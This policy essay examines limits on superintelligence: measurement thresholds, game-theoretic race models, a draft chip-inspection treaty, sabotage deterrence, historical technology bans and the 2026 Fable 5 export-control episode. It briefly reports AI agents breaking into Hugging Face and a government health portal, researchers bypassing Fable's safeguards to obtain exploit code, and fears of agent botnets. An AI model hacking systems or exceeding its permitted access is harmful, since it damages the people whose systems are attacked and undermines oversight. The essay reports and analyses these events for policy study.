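| Line | GPT-6.2 | AlphaFold | DeepSeek-R1 with longer reasoning | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds people across most domains | Depends on which people | Allowed | Forbidden only if tests show that it exceeds people | Test the model badly |
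| 10²⁵ training operations | Covered | Allowed | Allowed | Use better methods, or examples written by a larger model |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Allowed as a chatbot, perhaps forbidden as an agent | Allowed | Same as GPT-6.2, if it becomes capable enough | Let customers add the autonomy |
| Cross-entropy below 0.70 | Allowed | No score | Allowed | Put the effort into reasoning |

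The measures also differ in how early a developer can use them to check which side of the line it is on. A developer knows the compute before training starts, and it can track cross-entropy during training and stop at an agreed score. It can test abilities only once there is a model to test, and a model's autonomy may change every time someone connects it to a new tool. The measures available earliest are therefore the ones least related to what people fear.

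This is a good reason to combine them, as the Sanders–Casar bill does by using compute for the pause and a description for the permanent ban. A regulator could use compute to decide which companies must report and cross-entropy to decide when they must stop for testing. The tests would then determine whether a company may release the model and how much the model may do without supervision.

A model that is trained with little compute but becomes dangerous through long reasoning would still pass the first two checks. To detect it, regulators would also have to test models below the compute cap, and retest them when someone finds a better way to use them. The rules would then cover many more developers, including some whose model weights are already public and can't be recalled. Lowering the compute cap would help for a while, but the law would then also cover more harmless systems.

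## Could rival companies and countries be held to a limit?

Even if regulators could measure capability well, a limit would restrain only developers who accepted it or could be forced to comply. The usual reason to doubt that rivals would comply is that each company or country may prefer that everyone hold back, yet keep building because it expects the others to do the same. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk calls AI a fundamental risk to human civilization and has indicated that he joined the race because it would go ahead without him.

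### When is holding back the better choice?

Suppose that two countries could each build a superintelligence. A country that builds one alone gains V if all goes well. With probability p it loses control of the machine, and the catastrophe costs each country D. If its rival is holding back, the country can expect (1 − p) × V − p × D from building and nothing from holding back as well. It should therefore hold back when

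p > V/(V + D)

With V = 10 and D = 90, that means any risk above 10 percent.

Whether the country should build if its rival does depends on two further assumptions. Suppose that losing the race has a payoff of −10, and that if both build, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe stays the same. One country's prospects are then as follows.

| What happens | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 20% |
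|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Its rival builds alone | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

At a 5 percent risk, the country does better by building, whether or not its rival does. Both countries therefore build and lose 4.5 each, although both could have had 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is nearly worthless because each side gains by breaking it.

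At a 20 percent risk, building alone is a bad gamble, so a country that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to cheat. But if it expects the rival to build, it should build too, and lose 18 rather than 26. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above (1 − p)/(9p). The two sides therefore need less trust in each other when both believe the technology is more dangerous. The threshold is 81 percent when the risk is 12 percent, 44 percent when it is 20 percent, and 11 percent when it is 50 percent.

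Racing might also raise the risk, since developers in a hurry skip tests. If a race raised the risk from 20 percent to more than about 29 percent, a country should hold back even if its rival builds.

Companies face a similar choice with worse incentives, because most of the harm would fall on other people. A company whose owners counted only a tenth of D would go ahead at any risk below about 53 percent. But a government can bind all the companies in its country at once, while countries have no such authority above them. OpenAI said its pause in September put it at a disadvantage, and an American law could at least have removed the disadvantage against American rivals.

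### Would a moratorium serve a selfish state?

Roussel and colleagues developed this argument in a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, a leading state and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. A state that pauses runs no such risk but moves more slowly. A safe victory is worth 1, and loss of control is worth −C to everyone. A state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.

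A state whose rival is pausing should pause too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here s is the 85 percent chance that a racing winner keeps control, and q is the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. B, the advantage that racing gives over a rival that pauses, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A state therefore gains less by rushing when less is known about how to build a superintelligence. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing. The table applies both formulas to four cases, with σ at 0.1 in every case but the second.

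| Case | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: each does what it expects of the other | C above 8.9 |
| The same, with σ doubled to 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2: the same | C above 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, loser keeps 30% of the prize | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9: the same | C above 5.9 |
| Leader has an 88% chance of winning, winner takes everything | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses, the laggard races | C above 3.6 |

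A moratorium can therefore be in a state's own interest if it thinks losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good. A government that believed in a 15 percent chance of extinction would surely put C above 9 and pause without any treaty. No government has done so, which suggests that governments either don't believe the figure or don't think losing control would be so terrible. Roussel and colleagues based the 15 percent loosely on surveys of researchers and kept it fixed, varying only C.

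Their "pause" is also milder than a ban, because a state that pauses in the model can still win, more slowly and at no risk. Under a real moratorium, nobody would win for years. If equal rivals rate the present balance of power halfway between victory and defeat, and a state that cheats is certain to win, the cost at which neither wants to cheat rises from 1.6 to 2.3. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder with more players, and they note that real governments also have to win elections.

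The model assumes that both states see the same danger, with disagreement left to later work. In the simpler example, one doubting government is enough to start the race. If one country puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent, the less worried country will build whatever the other does. The worried country can see this, so it builds too, because by its own estimate it would lose 18 by building and 26 by holding back.

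A treaty could deter the doubter from building even if its view of the risk stayed the same. Building alone is worth 5 to the doubter. If inspectors had an even chance of stopping a secret project in time, a penalty greater than 5, or half the prize, would deter it. If they stopped nine projects in ten, a penalty of about 0.6 would be enough. Good inspection can therefore greatly reduce the need for severe punishment.

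Roussel and colleagues think states are coming to see loss of control over AI as more damaging. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks, and the government safety institutes founded since. But governments that express concern don't always support limits. Stan (2026) writes in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the US government planned to press other members of the G20, the group of major economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies.

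### Counting the chips

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025 is the most detailed attempt to provide for both inspection and penalties. The United States and China would lead it and at first be the only members of its executive council, so that changing the terms would need few signatures. Other states could join the council later. The draft aims to bring in every country by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and by sanctioning those that refuse. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries, if not enforced elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

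Verification starts with chips, because frontier training takes thousands of them and few factories can make them. Owners would have to report their chips. Governments would check the reports against supply records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers' accounts and inspections on demand, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors at those sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access, but Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the visits.

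The limit of 16 chips still allows some training. If 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, 16 of them would need more than five years to reach 10²⁴, the draft's ceiling. In under three weeks, they would pass 10²², above which a developer needs approval. A run of 10²⁷ operations would be far harder to conceal, since it would occupy about 83,000 H100s for a year. But if better methods cut the required compute to a third each year, after five years the same result would take only about 340 chips running for a year.

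The draft's ban on some research is meant to close this gap, but it is probably the weakest part of the scheme. Research requires very little that an inspector could see, unlike a data center, which needs a power line, so inspectors would have to enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers.

Inspection could also backfire. Roussel and colleagues explain that in an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, rivals who know too much about each other's progress may skimp on safety. Inspectors would ideally report whether a country was obeying the rules without revealing how close it was to a superintelligence, but that would be difficult for inspectors inside its main data center.

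Under the draft, members would respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If those failed, members would disrupt the project itself. That might stop a small country, but if the United States or China cheated, only the other would be strong enough to do much about it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also admit that the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian power, though they think it would open fewer than the present course. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that the political will is missing, so they propose building up to it in stages. Whether the agreement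 is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on p. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely would see little reason to give up decades of better AI to prevent it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state would spy on the project, corrupt the training run with a covert cyberattack and, if that failed, attack the power supply or the data center. A state that expected this would have little reason to try to build such an AI. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they recommend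 that states agree on how far each response might go and build data centers away from cities.

The threat of sabotage could restrain even a government that thinks superintelligence is safe, which a treaty that relies on shared fear could not. The worried country also has a strong motive to carry out the threat. In the example, it loses 26 if its rival builds alone, so it should accept any conflict in which it would lose less than that. But bombing a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could lead to far greater losses, and the rival knows this.

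The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in other ways. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but a training run that is about to produce something dangerous may look like any other. Sabotage might destroy the chips but leave copies of the weights and the researchers' knowledge. If AI research were speeding up sharply, a rival might have only weeks to notice and decide how to respond. An accident could also be mistaken for an attack. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might reasonably have suspected the American government.

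Deterrence and a treaty overlap. Deterrence would work better with the information that inspections provide, and the MIRI draft relies on a threat of disruption as its last resort. Inspections reduce the risk that one side misreads the other and attacks, which is a good reason to prefer a treaty if one is available.

### Would a ban only move the work elsewhere?

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, debated a ban on superintelligence in late 2025 with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark wanted AI companies to satisfy a regulator before releasing a dangerous product, as drug companies must. Ball doubted that a law could define superintelligence without also covering useful systems. He also objected that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe without building one, so a conditional ban would in practice give some government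 or group of governments the exclusive right to try. He thought such a monopoly would be more dangerous than competition among companies.

The MIRI draft partly addresses Ball's worry about monopoly, since it would bind governments as well as companies and put inspectors in state facilities. But if the conditions for lifting the ban were ever met, someone would have to be the first to resume development, and the draft's executive council could choose who. His worry is therefore a good one, though it applies mainly to how a ban ends.

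A ban might also send the work abroad, as Belrose predicted of a pause. But a frontier project needs chips and data centers, and the US government already restricts where both can go, out of rivalry. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has also announced penalties for American companies that build data centers outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Similar rules could keep a company from escaping an American limit by moving its work abroad.

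The US couldn't make China accept a limit by withholding advanced chips, at least not for long. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips still open to them because they were developing their own. He thought the firms were probably many years behind. Once China can make enough advanced chips itself, withholding them will no longer enforce a limit.

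In Roussel and colleagues' model, export controls widen the leader's lead, which makes it safer for the leader to pause but raises the C the laggard needs before it will stop from 1.6 to 3.6. Above 3.6, the leader pauses regardless and the laggard follows, so the two no longer need to trust each other.

Tegmark has argued that China's rulers have their own reason to avoid superintelligence, because a party that guards its power so carefully would not want to build something it couldn't control. This is plausible, and it would apply to any government that wants to stay in charge. But the argument works only if rulers believe they would probably fail to control superintelligence, since rulers confident of controlling it would find it very attractive.

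### What have governments agreed so far?

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's foreign ministry said the next round would take place in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 11 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

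Before the incident channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely reason to use the channel. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be near the most the two countries could agree on, given their relationship, partly because China is close enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up.

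A channel of this kind doesn't limit how capable anyone's AI becomes. It could still matter in the long run, because governments that see the same incidents may come to agree more about the risk, and cooperation fails in the two-country example when the countries' views of the risk differ widely.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that this had nothing to do with the competition over AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails"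 on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing. That same week he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States this month and wants to use it for a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was near a tipping point. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

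His proposed Manchester Compact has four parts, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. People would stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public would share the benefits. None of these parts sets a limit on capability, although the first might require one if read strictly. The institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami later this month.

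According to Politico reporting relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, few people know what form the compact will take, and it would need American and Chinese approval. One senior figure called the plan almost a coalition of the willing. A coalition without the United States and China would leave out the companies that build nearly all frontier models. Burnham will probably avoid any major step in Miami and begin private talks instead. He hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, though he concedes that the world can't wait until then to act.

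## Have societies given up dangerous technologies before?

The researcher Katja Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people stop useful technologies all the time. Many people think this has never happened, and so doubt that any agreement could hold AI back. Grace listed technologies that safety or ethical concerns had slowed or blocked, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to reduce global warming). American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

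Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in *Can a technology really be stopped?*. They point out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, and that every American state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. They believe governments regulate medicine, housing and nuclear power far too much, and so could surely restrain AI as well. But many of these examples, such as licensing hairdressers, show governments making something slower or more expensive without banning it. That would be enough for pacing, but not for prohibition.

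Critics of such lists reply that the abandoned technologies had little commercial value, or that people only postponed them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* partly supports the first objection. It summarizes Jeffrey Heninger's studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. But it is hard to see how anyone could charge the world for cooler weather, whereas AI companies can charge their customers. It is also hard to see how much more Pfizer would have earned by selling its covid vaccine a month sooner. AI Impacts could not tell whether the real temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this the best reason to doubt that they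 show strong resistance to temptation.

Six cases give a better idea of when restraint works.

### Recombinant DNA and biological weapons

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held off after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone only the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were experiments with animal tumor viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

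Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, and many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that few laboratories could do the work and that their leaders mostly knew one another. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the moratorium with rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years, when the feared epidemics did not appear. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by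 engineered bacteria.

The halt lasted about seven months, so critics are right to call it a postponement. But Berg and his colleagues had asked only that researchers wait until someone had tried to assess the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Treaties rarely work this way. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds none that sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly explain how a single country can leave. A conditional prohibition of superintelligence would therefore be more like Berg's letter than like any of those treaties.

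Biological weapons were a much harder case. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, a decision that later encouraged Bill Joy. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear ones. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975. Members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, though they could still study diseases to defend against them. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

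The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes presented as a civilian drug business, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons, and tried to breed bacteria that antibiotics could not kill, a kind of experiment Berg's committee had asked biologists not to do. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments did not learn how large the program was until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

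The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, broke it for well over a decade, and nobody could prove it. Most other members seem to have complied. Nearly every country has now joined, and no government openly defends having biological weapons. But the Soviet case is very discouraging for anyone designing an AI treaty, because the forbidden work looked like permitted work from outside, and Soviet leaders suspected that the Americans were cheating too.

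### Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

From 1939, before the atomic bomb existed, some physicists stopped publishing their work on fission to keep it from Germany. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet bomb project.

The 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear weapons would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from this failure. One is that rivals are unlikely to think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

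The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 preserved the lead of the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, yet most countries accepted it. The five kept their bombs and promised to work toward disarmament. The others gave up the right to build any in return for help with nuclear power, and many of them could also rely on an ally's bombs for protection. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that uranium and plutonium stay in civilian use. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

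The treaty has had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program while it was a member under inspection, and inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq lost a war in 1991. India never joined, and made its first bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one of the clearest precedents for governing advanced AI. It is a good precedent for keeping a technology from spreading. But the countries that already had nuclear weapons kept improving them, and together had about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. A similar agreement on AI would restrict every country except those most likely to build a superintelligence.

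The most complete success was the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required members to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to phase them out by 1996 and poor countries by 2010. Members could not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and a fund helped poorer members pay for new equipment. Every country eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

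DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years but changed sides in the late 1980s, when it expected to be able to sell replacements. Cheating was also hard to hide, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again.

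### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. Doctors already had a way to keep a father's HIV from reaching his child, so the editing exposed the girls to risks for very little medical benefit. Any unintended changes might pass to their own children.

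Three years earlier, an international meeting of scientists in Washington had called such births irresponsible until researchers resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to allow them. The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions. The scientists' declaration did not stop He, but nearly all his colleagues condemned what he had done, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child was born in 2019, and no others are known. About 75 countries prohibit the practice.

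Grace finds this case striking because many countries held back without any treaty, even though a country that edited its children's genes might gain an advantage. But that advantage is remote. Few traits depend on a single gene, the children would take 20 years to grow up, and couples who carry a serious disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening their embryos. The restraint may also be weakening. Since 2025, several startups have said they want to develop embryo editing.

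The newest of the six cases is mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. The scientists, some of whom had been working toward making one, asked researchers not to do so and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe.

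No law enforces this request, and scientists have given up very little so far by following it. A mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away in 2024, and chemists can still make mirror-image molecules for drugs without making anything alive. It is too early to say whether the restraint will last. But this is the closest parallel to the proposed ban on superintelligence, because in both cases people want to stop something before it exists, for fear that a single release could not be undone.

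### Where does AI fit?

The table compares the six cases and frontier AI on five features that seem to affect whether restraint holds. The entries are rough judgments.

| Technology | Who could build it | How visible the work is | Profit | Military value | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Low, except to colleagues | Little yet, large later | Some | Safer bacteria and sealed laboratories |
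| Biological weapons | Dozens of countries | Very low | None | Uncertain | Other weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | Two or three countries at first, perhaps 40 now | High for fuel and tests | Little | Very high | An ally's protection |
| Edited babies | Many clinics and laboratories | Low | Modest | Almost none | Embryo screening |
| CFCs | A few dozen manufacturers | High | Moderate | Slight | Good replacements |
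| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Low | Little | Low, since they could kill their makers too | Mirror-image molecules |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | High for data centers, low for research | Very high | Very high | Narrow AI, for some uses |

No single feature decides the outcome. Nine countries have nuclear weapons even though they are hard to hide, and gene-edited babies remain very rare even though they are easy to hide. Restraint was easiest where the people who could build a technology didn't much want it, or could get most of what they wanted another way. These examples also make restraint look more successful than it has been, since people tend to remember the attempts that worked. One that didn't last was a five-year ban on dropping bombs from balloons and similar craft, adopted at a conference at The Hague in 1899. By 1907 several major powers had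 begun to take airships seriously, and they refused to renew the ban.

Few companies are at the frontier of AI so far, which makes it easier to control than gene editing. To keep chips as easy to monitor as they are now, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also ban research into ways of making chips that nobody could track. But activity inside a data center is harder to monitor. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant under construction soon becomes obvious, whereas a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. A developer could therefore hide forbidden work among permitted work, as happened in the Soviet institutes.

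AI resembles the failed cases most in its profitability and military value. The nuclear powers never gave up a weapon they thought their survival depended on. AI offers a comparable military advantage, along with enormous commercial revenue, which the bomb never brought in. Narrow AI could provide some of what people hope to get from a superintelligence, such as new drugs, but not the power to dominate a rival. The objection about commercial value is therefore mostly correct. None of the six cases shows countries giving up something this profitable and this useful in war.

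Grace answers that a superintelligence nobody can control has no such value. People don't need a treaty to stop them from eating sand, she writes, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same, and think the obstacle is that people haven't understood the danger. Nixon's decision gives this argument some support, since his own advisers thought the weapon he gave up was of little use. But governments would have to be convinced before any disaster happened. The risk that a weapon might harm its owner also doesn't deter everyone, since Soviet leaders apparently thought plague and smallpox were worth having.

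The complaint about postponement is weaker, because a delay can be useful. Biologists used a seven-month delay to agree on safer methods. Taboos can also end suddenly. According to AI Impacts, papers on geoengineering increased more than twentyfold within two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on studying it.

A limit on superintelligence would also have to work better than most of these agreements did. AI Impacts points out that with most past technologies, the danger grew roughly with how much of the technology people built. The world has survived four nuclear powers beyond those the 1968 treaty recognized, but it might not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence.

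### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 US government action briefly took a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against cyberattacks, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios reporting quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

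On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and said that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

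The government's legal theory was that letting a foreigner use the model amounted to exporting it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep exports from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither fitted the order well. The regulation applies to particular countries, but the order covered foreigners everywhere. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export.

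Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The government might reply that a rival could train its own model on enough of those answers, but the export rules let companies share finished programs with foreigners in the United States, even though an engineer can reconstruct the source code with enough work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority was at least plausible. He argued that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set clear standards and a procedure.

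A legal technology company with Canadian engineers sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned on 1 July. The company then dropped its case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no court ruled on whether the order was legal.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter and promised officials earlier access to future models. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger.

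Liron Shapira, who hosts a YouTube channel about AI risk, was pleased anyway. His *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* called the government's handling a "clown show" but said it proved that governments can pause AI. The order does prove that one letter can cut users off from a model within hours when the model runs on servers its developer controls. But it did not forbid training. Anthropic kept the weights and could have gone on building a successor, though without letting its foreign researchers use the two models. The same letter would have been useless against a model whose weights anyone can download. And 18 days of pressure on one company is little evidence of whether a government would hold back a whole industry for years over the objections of investors and rival countries.

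Customers could also switch to foreign companies. According to Lawfare, competitors used the episode to win over users who no longer trusted American suppliers. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade, which gave them a reason to join, whereas foreign competitors stood to gain customers if Washington repeated the Fable order.

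## Is pacing enough, or should superintelligence be prohibited?

The government withdrew Fable for only 18 days, using export rules written for other purposes. Since the summer of 2026, people who want more lasting limits have backed two programs. AI companies and many of their employees favor pacing, while a group of politicians and campaigners wants to make superintelligence illegal.

### The call for pacing

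On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

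The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace that work. They wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Rivals could sign because signing required no immediate sacrifice, but the request addressed a practical problem. A company that slows down while it can't check what its competitors are doing may fall behind, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described.

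In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He also feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident with better agents. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of that kind might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

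Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. This partly answers Nora Belrose's objection to a halt. Amodei agrees that safety researchers need capable models, but he believes they now have them.

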